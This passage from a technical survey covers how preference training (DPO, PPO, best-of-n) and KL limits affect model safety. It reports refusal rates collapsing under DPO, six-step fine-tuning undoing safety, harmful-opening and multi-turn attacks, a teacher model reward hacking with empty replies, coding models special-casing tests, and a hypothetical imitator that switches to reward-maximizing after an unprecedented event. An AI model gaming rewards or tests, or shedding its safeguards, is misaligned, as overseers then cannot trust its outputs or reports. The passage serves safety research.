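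They reproduced it in a very simple setting, where the model read one statement and answered in a single token whether it agreed. They first gave the model supervised training on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never". Earlier work had attributed the effect to limited model capacity or interference between training examples, but neither is a likely cause when training uses a single prompt with one-token answers.

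The cause lies in how a language model picks a token. The network turns the prompt into a vector $h$, and each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$. The token's score is the inner product of the two, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. To widen the gap between winner and loser, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. The log-probability of any third token $z$ then changes in proportion to

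$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for every token. If the winner and loser mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of what they share. The direction that remains may have little to do with the winner's meaning, and another token may fit it better.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how. The first coordinate stands for negation and the second for some unrelated property. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-0.5, 1)$, and the table shows the effect of moving $h$ by that amount while keeping the token vectors fixed.

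| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | 0 | 60% | 42% |
| Never | (2.5, 0) | −1.25 | 30% | 6% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +2 | 10% | 52% |

The model started out twice as likely to answer "No" as "Never" and is now seven times as likely. This improves its DPO loss, but it now answers "Yes" more than half the time.

For answers of many tokens, the network's internal vectors at each position matter too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes over the tokens of the winner, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

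$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers in a pair more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement for such pairs. The researchers tested this by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and running DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers gained probability. Beyond those, the higher a group's score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, without exception. Two other similarity measures, one based on the wording and one on the final hidden vector, did not predict displacement.

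### How refusal training lowered refusal

Razin and colleagues then turned to safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two answers from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer in a pair was a refusal, the researchers marked it as preferred. Otherwise, they used a reward model to choose the preferred answer. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

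On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Because the models already refused so often, both answers in the preference pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO therefore mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal over another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and compliance became more likely.

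For a long answer, the freed probability is only part of the explanation, because the exact wording of a hundred-token refusal has a tiny probability to begin with. But the same weights produce every other refusal, so an update that makes one wording less likely tends to make similar wordings less likely too.

This failure would be hard to detect from KL divergence. If every prompt had the average refusal rate, lowering that rate from 74.4% to 33.4% would require a KL of only 0.37 nats, and raising it to 100% would require 0.30 nats. Two methods could therefore produce almost the same KL on these prompts, even though one model refuses every request and the other complies with two in three.

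This result also complicates the idea that DPO fails only because its data come from elsewhere, since the pairs here were the model's own answers. Xu and colleagues also used the model's own answers, but they repeated DPO and got 99.9% safe answers. The repetition may explain the difference. If displacement makes a model comply more often, the next round of sampling will pick up the compliant answers, and the new pairs can rank them below refusals. A single fixed dataset doesn't allow this correction.

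### When a falling likelihood is harmless

A fall in the winner's probability is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. Developers usually run supervised training on the winning answers before DPO, so the winners look roughly like samples from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that the average change in the winners' log-probability is then close to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

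The right-hand side is zero when training begins and negative once the model has changed. Any method that improves on the reference model has to move away from it, so by this measure the winners will become less likely. In their summarization experiments, summary quality first rose as the winners became less likely and fell only after a certain point.

The harm depends on which answers gain probability. In the single-token experiments, "Yes" often lost probability to "yes" or to the same word with a space in front, which is a harmless change. A summarizer that becomes less likely to write one summary will usually write another, but a model that becomes less likely to refuse a dangerous request may well comply. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, because direct preference methods work well there, but they say it is hard to predict in general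 which kind of answer will gain.

Displacement is therefore most dangerous when the two answers in a pair are similar and the most likely alternative to both is harmful. The likelihood falls in both this case and the harmless one, so a developer has to sample the trained model and check its outputs.

### Repairs for safety training with DPO

Similar pairs cause the damage, so one fix is to remove them. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the winners also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO on human-labeled answers from a varied set of other models caused no displacement either. Those pairs were safer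 here than the model's own because the two answers in each pair differed more.

Another repair changes the loss. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compared DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels to reorder or drop pairs, on models from eight open families. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much harder to misuse, but the models also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. IPO caused little extra refusal and improved safety only slightly. Razin and colleagues had found the opposite problem with DPO, which made their models refuse too little. Much of the difference probably comes from the data, since most pairs in the earlier experiment compared two refusals, while the safety dataset here also contains pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer.

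DPO and SafeDPO also made the winners much less likely when Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked them on Gemma-2. Their own loss, Suan, adds a term that DPO lacks:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta\sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}}\log\cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The first part raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Its effect weakens once the model ranks them correctly, and $\tau$ adjusts how soon it weakens. The second part pulls each answer's probability back towards its value under the reference model. Cutting both answers' probabilities to a tenth leaves the DPO loss unchanged but adds about $1.1\beta$ to this one.

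In their tests, Suan came close to DPO on safety without DPO's extra refusals or loss of quality. They tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, which favors Suan. However, Suan also produced more helpful and less over-cautious models when they varied $\beta$ for Suan, DPO and SafeDPO on Llama-3.1. The same test confirmed that $\beta$ is a poor guide to how far DPO moves a model. At $\beta = 0.01$, the DPO model's answers were so poor that its safety score was meaningless.

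### Training on the model's own answers

In on-policy DPO, the current model answers each prompt several times, a reward model ranks the answers, and the model is trained on the best and worst as a preference pair. The loss is the same as in ordinary DPO and only the data differ, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the data.

In theory, the training method should have no effect. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) extends the equivalence between PPO and DPO to any amount of preference data, as long as the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and optimization is exact. A reward model can't contain any information that its training comparisons lacked, and sampling from the policy adds none.

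In practice, on-policy training did better than offline training. A revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compared the two on small Pythia models that summarized Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. After one pass through the data with ordinary DPO, which is offline, the 1.4-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summary 49.7% of the time, and a second pass raised this to 52.2%. On-policy DPO reached 56.1% with the same starting model, the same human comparisons and as many updates as one offline pass. When on-policy DPO started from the finished DPO model instead, it reached 59.3%.

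Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and favor the one that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a network needs fewer comparisons to learn a good reward model than to learn a good policy directly. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size. The explanation also predicts that the advantage of on-policy training should vanish when judging is no easier than writing, which they tested on two tasks. With two-word summaries, on-policy DPO won 23.2% of comparisons, compared with 21.9% for ordinary DPO. When the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, on-policy DPO gave no improvement.

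Other researchers explain the gap differently. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes it to the regularization in offline methods, which fails to keep the model near its reference when none of the data come from the model being trained. The paper proposes reweighting the data to correct this. Swamy and colleagues found evidence that regularization is not the whole explanation. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes the gain from on-policy training in terms of how much of the range of possible answers the data cover, but the importance-sampling paper cites earlier experiments in which coverage did not convincingly explain it.

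Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* and, like Swamy and colleagues, credited the separate preference model. He then built an offline method that first trains such a model and then uses it to guide the policy. It performed about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42% less training time. If that result holds up, it is more useful to distinguish methods by whether they learn a separate preference model than by whether they sample during training. However, these studies mostly measured answer quality, and a higher win rate need not mean fewer safety failures.

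The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that on-policy preference training, which uses fresh samples from the model, can expose ranking errors that a fixed dataset hides, but only among answers the model produces. Training will probably never correct a harmful answer that the model gives once in a million tries.

### Is reinforcement learning itself riskier?

AI safety researchers have also debated online whether reinforcement learning is inherently more dangerous than training that resembles prediction. One participant argued that a developer who could reach the same outcome without RL would often understand the problem better and often get a safer result. A KL penalty only discourages a model from leaving its reference distribution, whereas a prediction loss ties it to a distribution directly, which might prevent some kinds of collapse. The participant called this argument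 an intuition without strong evidence. They were fairly comfortable with RL kept within reasonable bounds, and warned that a replacement could be worse in ways that are harder to see. DPO supports that warning, since it replaces RL with a classification loss on fixed data and can reduce refusals in ways that are easy to miss.

The debate also concerns which algorithms the older warnings were about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of agents that seek reward for its own sake described systems that learn to estimate future reward. In the policy-gradient methods common for language models, the reward mostly sets how strongly an update reinforces each sampled answer. Some participants concluded that these methods are much less worrying. Others replied that this conclusion could lead people to make the opposite mistake and assume that such training can never produce a system that plans and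 optimizes. One participant also set language models aside, arguing that RL on human preferences adds no new capabilities. That reason is weaker now, because developers use on-policy RL to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, as Swamy and colleagues note.

A third position is that the risk comes from online learning, whether or not it is RL. Its proponent blamed the instability of online training for most of the well-known examples of reward hacking, such as the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Offline RL, by contrast, has proved surprisingly robust to badly specified rewards. Critics replied that this robustness comes from pessimism about actions missing from the data, which keeps the agent close to what it has seen and would also stop it from learning the new skills developers want. The proponent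 countered that some of these agents had learned to hop continuously from demonstrations that often ended in a fall. One skeptic doubted part of the evidence and estimated a roughly 80% chance that a better-designed version of one of the tested systems would have responded to the reward.

Offline RL is pessimistic, meaning it penalizes answers that are missing from the data. The DPO loss has no such penalty, so evidence that offline RL tolerates a bad reward doesn't carry over to DPO.

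## The case for direction: large safety changes at small KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its reference model, but not in which direction. In the earlier example, a model that went from refusing harmful requests 99% of the time to refusing them 1% of the time moved by 4.5 nats on those prompts. A model that goes from 1% refusal to 99% also moves by 4.5 nats, but it gains a safeguard instead of losing one.

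On this view, a model becomes unsafe because of what the reward or training data select for, and how far training moves it from the initial model matters much less. Gao and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They found that KL gives clean trends within one method, but they warned against using it to compare methods.

### Averaging over prompts

If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the loss of refusals in that example adds just 0.0045 nats to the average KL. A model with a KL of 0.0045 nats on every prompt would have the same average, but its refusal rate could not have changed by more than 5 percentage points on any prompt.

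A KL penalty doesn't protect rare prompts either, because the tilted policy on each prompt depends on the rewards for that prompt and not on how often it occurs. Suppose all refusals get one score and all compliant answers get another. For refusals to fall from 99% to 1%, the odds of complying have to rise by a factor of $99^2 = 9{,}801$, which requires compliance to score $\beta \ln 9{,}801 \approx 9.2\beta$ higher. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is 0.92 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.92 corresponds to a predicted 71% of annotators preferring the compliant answer. So a moderate error in the reward model, confined to harmful requests, is enough to remove almost all refusals.

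Measuring KL separately on harmful prompts can reveal safety changes that an average over mostly general prompts would hide. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to be safer, compares the trained model with its base model on a safety dataset and a general one. KL was high throughout the answers on the safety data and very low on the general data. Here training made the model safer, but KL could have been just as large if training had made it less safe, so the developer still has to read the answers to tell which happened.

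### What a KL limit guarantees

A limit on KL also limits how far the rate of any behavior on a prompt can move, by Pinsker's inequality. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) extends this to a set of prompts. The average change in a behavior's rate is at most the square root of half the average KL, provided that both averages cover the same prompts in the same context. In the example above, the bound allows the overall refusal rate to change by 4.7 percentage points. The actual change is 0.098 points, because only one prompt in a thousand changed. The bound holds, but it doesn't help a developer who cares about that one prompt.

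To be sure that refusal on those prompts moves by no more than 10 points, the developer would need an average KL below $0.02/1{,}000 = 0.00002$ nats. At 2 nats or more on a prompt, Pinsker's inequality does not limit the change in refusal. The PPO runs in the film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues had target KLs of 3 to 12 nats, all above 2 nats.

The guarantee is stronger for behaviors that the reference model almost never shows. Grouping answers by whether they show the behavior can't increase the KL, so the two-outcome formula gives the highest rate that the behavior can reach within a KL budget. The table compares that rate with Pinsker's limit for a behavior that starts at a rate of one in a million.

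| KL on the prompt | Pinsker's limit on the change | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 10 points | 0.29% |
| 0.5 nats | 50 points | 5.1% |
| 2 nats | none | 18% |
| 10 nats | none | 76% |

A behavior that is impossible under the original policy stays impossible at any finite KL divergence, which is an advantage of KL over other measures of distance. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares KL with total variation distance, the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event. A limit of 10 percentage points on total variation would let a behavior go from impossible to 10% likely.

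However, the reference model has to rule out the bad behavior, and a model that imitates people may not. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so an optimized policy can be close to a predictive model that is itself close to the people it imitates, and still do things those people would never do. The predictive model has to leave some probability on actions that its training data doesn't rule out, and an optimizer can raise that probability.

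The researchers tested this with a written conversation between a teacher and a student. The open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model for the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply between 0 and 1, and PPO trained the teacher to raise that score. They designed the teacher's network so that its KL divergence from the reference model over a whole conversation could not exceed a set budget.

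At 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then usually sent empty replies too, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the teacher's first few empty replies. After those, another empty reply was the natural continuation and added almost no KL divergence. At 10 nats, the teacher sent empty replies less reliably. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time.

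Twenty nats spread over the conversation's 256 tokens is a small change per token, less than 0.08 nats. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer and kept the total budget fixed, KL per token fell, but empty replies were about as common at 10 nats and more common at 20, so they recommend thinking in terms of total KL. The size of the KL budget still mattered, since GPT-3.5 preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat one in 82.3% of comparisons. But the teachers gave empty replies because of how the classifier scored them.

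Their theoretical result is more pessimistic, although it concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. One such program behaves like a person until some event that has never happened before and then maximizes reward. It fits all past data, so the imitator still gives it some probability. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, that probability is high enough for an optimizer to switch to the program at a small KL divergence. The KL divergence needed doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data makes the remaining unprecedented events more complex, but only slowly. Real models are not such imitators. The experiment showed that a trained model can switch to a simple, unwanted pattern at a small KL divergence, but it didn't show a teacher taking control of its own reward.

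### KL on prompts outside the training set

Pinsker's inequality covers only the prompts on which somebody measured KL. During training those are the training prompts, and the developer usually cares about others. Latif and colleagues explain the gap using the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how strongly each direction of change in the weights alters the model's answers on the training prompts. For a small change $u$ in the weights, the average KL on those prompts is approximately

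$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top F\, u$$

If $F$ is 10,000 times smaller in one direction than in another, the weights can move 100 times as far in the first direction for the same KL. Moving that far may barely change the model's outputs on most training prompts but change them a lot on prompts outside the training set. It may also have a large effect on a few rare training prompts, because $F$ is an average over prompts.

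Their own experiment has a gap of this kind. They tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, by training it with a system prompt that told it to assess each request and refuse harmful ones. They then tested it without that prompt, because users of an open model can leave it out. One method they compared was GRPO with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty applied only with the system prompt in place, so it did not limit how far the model could diverge without the prompt.

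The logged KL in that GRPO run stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Answers averaged roughly 750 tokens, so the KL could add up to about 1.4 nats per answer. At that level, Pinsker's inequality would allow a change of up to 84 percentage points, even on the training prompts. Latif and colleagues also caution that the logged value is a biased estimate of the KL, because the sampling settings meant that answers were not drawn from the model's own probabilities.

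The share of unsafe answers without the system prompt barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.3%. Accuracy on 200 math problems fell from 93% to 88%, a drop that was borderline statistically significant and partly due to unfinished answers. The run therefore illustrates why a small training KL guarantees little, but it is not an example of safety collapsing at small KL.

Their preferred method limits distance differently. It tries many random changes to the weights, moves towards those that earn more reward, and steadily pulls all weights back towards their starting values, including weights that the training prompts are not sensitive to. The method cut unsafe answers to 9.9%, compared with 13.8% without the pull, so a tighter limit on movement went with a larger improvement in safety. The evidence is thin because they trained one small model once per method and did not measure how far the weights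 had moved.

Latif and colleagues also measured models from the OLMo 3 family, which fit the direction view better. The family includes several 7-billion-parameter models, called RL-Zero, that were trained with reinforcement learning for different purposes. The base model answered SORRY-Bench's harmful requests unsafely 39.0% of the time.

| RL-Zero version | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% |
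| Mix | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Math | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

Reinforcement learning made one version much safer than the base model and another considerably less safe. The versions also differ in their training data, and nobody reported their KL from the base model, so the comparison can't rule out that distance contributed. A cleaner test would hold the method and the amount of training fixed and change only the content of the training data, as in the comparison of secure with insecure code.

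### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

The KL of a single answer is a sum over its tokens, so the same total can be spread evenly or concentrated in a few of them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with the unaligned base models, measuring KL at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

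A language model tends to continue an answer in the way it began. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the unaligned base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin. If an answer starts in some other way, the rest comes from a distribution close to the base model's.

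The same concentration makes safety easy to undo. Qi and colleagues reported that six gradient steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the harmful-answer rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest KL changes were again at the opening tokens. Six steps is very little optimization, but the KL on the harmful prompts is large, at least 3.3 nats by the two-outcome formula.

Two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described current safety alignment as shallow, so the pattern is probably not limited to older models. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Supervised training pushes up the score of each target token with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, $p$ may be 0.05,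 so the push is strong. A few words later, the base model can predict how the refusal continues, and if $p$ has reached 0.99, the push is almost zero. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both losses at the start of training.

The theorem assumes that the later tokens are almost certain. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but the paper describes values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. The measurements therefore support a weaker form of the argument.

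*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes a similar claim for reinforcement learning from human feedback, arguing that early tokens receive gradient from many terms of the loss because they influence every later prediction. Qi and colleagues add a reason specific to reinforcement learning. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never samples an answer that begins harmfully, so the reward can't teach it to recover from one. If these explanations are right, shallow alignment comes more from the structure of language and the training data than from the choice of method.

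Developers can change which tokens the KL divergence falls on. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write a short assessment of the request and then a decision, and the divergence from the unaligned model spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to refuse even when its answer has already begun harmfully. The full method, DOOR, also lowers the probability of known harmful answers, and a variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that turn an answer into a refusal. The table shows results on Llama-3-8B. The second column is the share of harmful answers when the start of a harmful answer is already written, and the third is the share when a user leads up to the request over several turns. The last column is accuracy on HellaSwag, a test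 of everyday reasoning.

| Training | Harmful opening | Several turns | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| Supervised, with harmful openings | 7.1% | 51.1% | 56.4% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 57.3% |

Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence of these models from the starting model on malicious requests. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens. Supervised training with harmful openings moved the model much further, and more evenly across the answer. W-DOOR moved it furthest, and the resulting model was the safest in the table and lost almost none of its general ability.

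Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger robustness requires moving further from the unaligned model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that failures grow with KL, at least when the starting model is itself unsafe. However, they base their conclusion on a correlation across a handful of training methods on two small models, and the extra distance brought little protection in multi-turn conversations. It also came with slightly more refusals of harmless requests, 44.0% for W-DOOR against 40.9% for the starting model.

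### Catastrophic Goodhart

In all these examples, KL is small only because the average covers the wrong prompts or tokens. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso asked whether optimization can go badly wrong even when the total KL is close to zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of an answer and $X$ is the error. The outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$, and light-tailed otherwise. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

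The proof builds such a policy. Let $c$ be the desired increase in average reward, and choose a threshold $t$ much larger than $c$. The new policy gives answers that score above $t$ with total probability $c/t$, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Those answers add at least $t \times c/t = c$ to the average. If $\bar F(t)$ is the reference model's own probability of scoring above $t$, the KL is approximately

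$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the expression goes to zero as $t$ increases. The table gives values for $c = 10$, with a heavy tail of $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ and a light tail of $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Answers above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
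| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy gives a vastly overrated answer once in 100,000 times, which raises its average reward by at least 10 while its KL stays practically zero. Kwa and colleagues also show that if true quality is light-tailed, its improvement goes to zero as KL does, so all of the gain in reward is error. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the tilted policy doesn't exist because its normalizing sum $Z$ is infinite, so the argument that several methods share one optimum no longer applies.

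If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit. Whether more optimization helps or does nothing depends on the shape of the error distribution.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models, and 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for typical answers, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average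 reward by only about 0.02.

So the theorem probably doesn't describe the reward models they tested. They could not search all possible strings, and a reward model from another developer could behave differently. No reward over a finite set of strings is strictly heavy-tailed, so the theorem's relevance depends on whether the reward resembles a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

Training may also fail to find the policies in the proof. In the last row of the table, the reference model gives an answer above the threshold with probability $10^{-18}$. PPO would never sample one, just as it would miss the glitch string in the earlier example. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, reward and KL are more likely to grow together than KL is to shrink to zero. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, where a model could fall back towards the base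 model's quality and use the freed KL to exploit errors in the reward.

A developer can rule out the theorem's case by bounding the reward, and some rewards are already bounded, such as the pass-or-fail checks often used to train reasoning models. But Kwa and colleagues note that bounding can create a new error where the true value is heavy-tailed. If a developer clipped the reward of a stock-trading agent, the agent would learn to ignore rare large gains and losses, even though they matter a great deal.

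Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, because the reassuring result also requires errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the reward is correct on average at every level of quality, but is exact for very good and very bad answers and noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then all go to middling answers whose scores were raised by noise, and strong selection for reward brings quality back to the average. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, although heavy-tailed error in OpenAI's reward models could also explain it.

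Bounded rewards can also send a model in the wrong direction. Suppose a coding model fails a task 90% of the time, solves it properly 5% of the time and writes special cases for the tests the other 5%. A check based only on test results can't distinguish the last two. Full optimization against it gives a model that always passes but cheats half the time, at a KL of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. Full optimization against a check that also detects special cases gives a model that always solves the task properly, at a KL of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats. A KL limit of 2.5 nats would allow the first model and rule out the second.

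## Do the methods follow the same curve at equal KL divergence?

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence is the most direct way to test whether failures depend on the amount of optimization or the method. If only the amount matters, plotting the true quality of the answers against KL divergence should give the same curve for every method. Gao and colleagues made this comparison for best-of-n sampling and PPO and got two different curves. Quality rose, peaked and then fell with both methods, but this took far more KL divergence with PPO.

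The curves in this section measure answer quality, as scored by a reward model or a language-model judge. They don't measure how often models refused or lied. The results still matter for safety, because if a KL limit doesn't carry over from one method to another for answer quality, a developer has little reason to expect it to carry over for refusals.

### A reward model in place of people

Overoptimization is hard to measure with human raters because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes a large number of ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. In each pair of answers, they always labeled the one this "gold" model scored higher as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10% for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion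 parameters.

They then optimized a GPT-3-type model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, while the gold model scored the results. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero. Best-of-n went up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is a KL divergence of about 10 nats by the usual formula. They ran PPO without a KL penalty.

The gold model makes mistakes, but this setup treats its scores as the truth. One test question was a riddle that asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Scores for single questions vary erratically like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over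 many questions.

### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. The RL formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

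The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For RL, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The coefficients differ between the methods, so the curves peak at different KLs. The curves also have different shapes. The table shows how much of each method's peak gain in gold reward remains at multiples of the KL where that method peaks.

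| KL relative to the peak | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Same | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence where that gain peaks, while RL does so at about 7.4 times. A developer who optimizes past the peak therefore loses quality faster with best-of-n, even after adjusting for the different positions of the peaks.

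The formulas also predict how much a better reward model helps. For both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and for RL, the same $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size. In an invented example, a larger proxy cuts $\beta$ by a fifth, which raises $\alpha/\beta$ from 2 to 2.5. The peak KL then grows by a factor of 1.6 for best-of-n and 2.7 for RL, so a KL limit can depend strongly on the quality of the reward model.

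### Why quality falls after the peak

Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of each formula to different kinds of error. The simplest is noise that is independent of quality. If this noise is normally distributed and varies as much as quality does, only half of the gain in proxy reward is real. But the real gain still grows with the proxy reward, so such noise can't reverse the improvement, just as in the light-tailed case described earlier.

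The researchers attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data, which the model starts to produce as PPO changes it. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They associate this effect with the $\beta$ term.

They also describe a third kind of error, in which the model actively manipulates the reward model. They expected their models to be too weak for that and warned that the laws might break down for stronger ones. Current models are far more capable than the one they optimized, so the curves are a weak basis for predicting deliberate exploitation.

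### PPO spends more KL for the same gain

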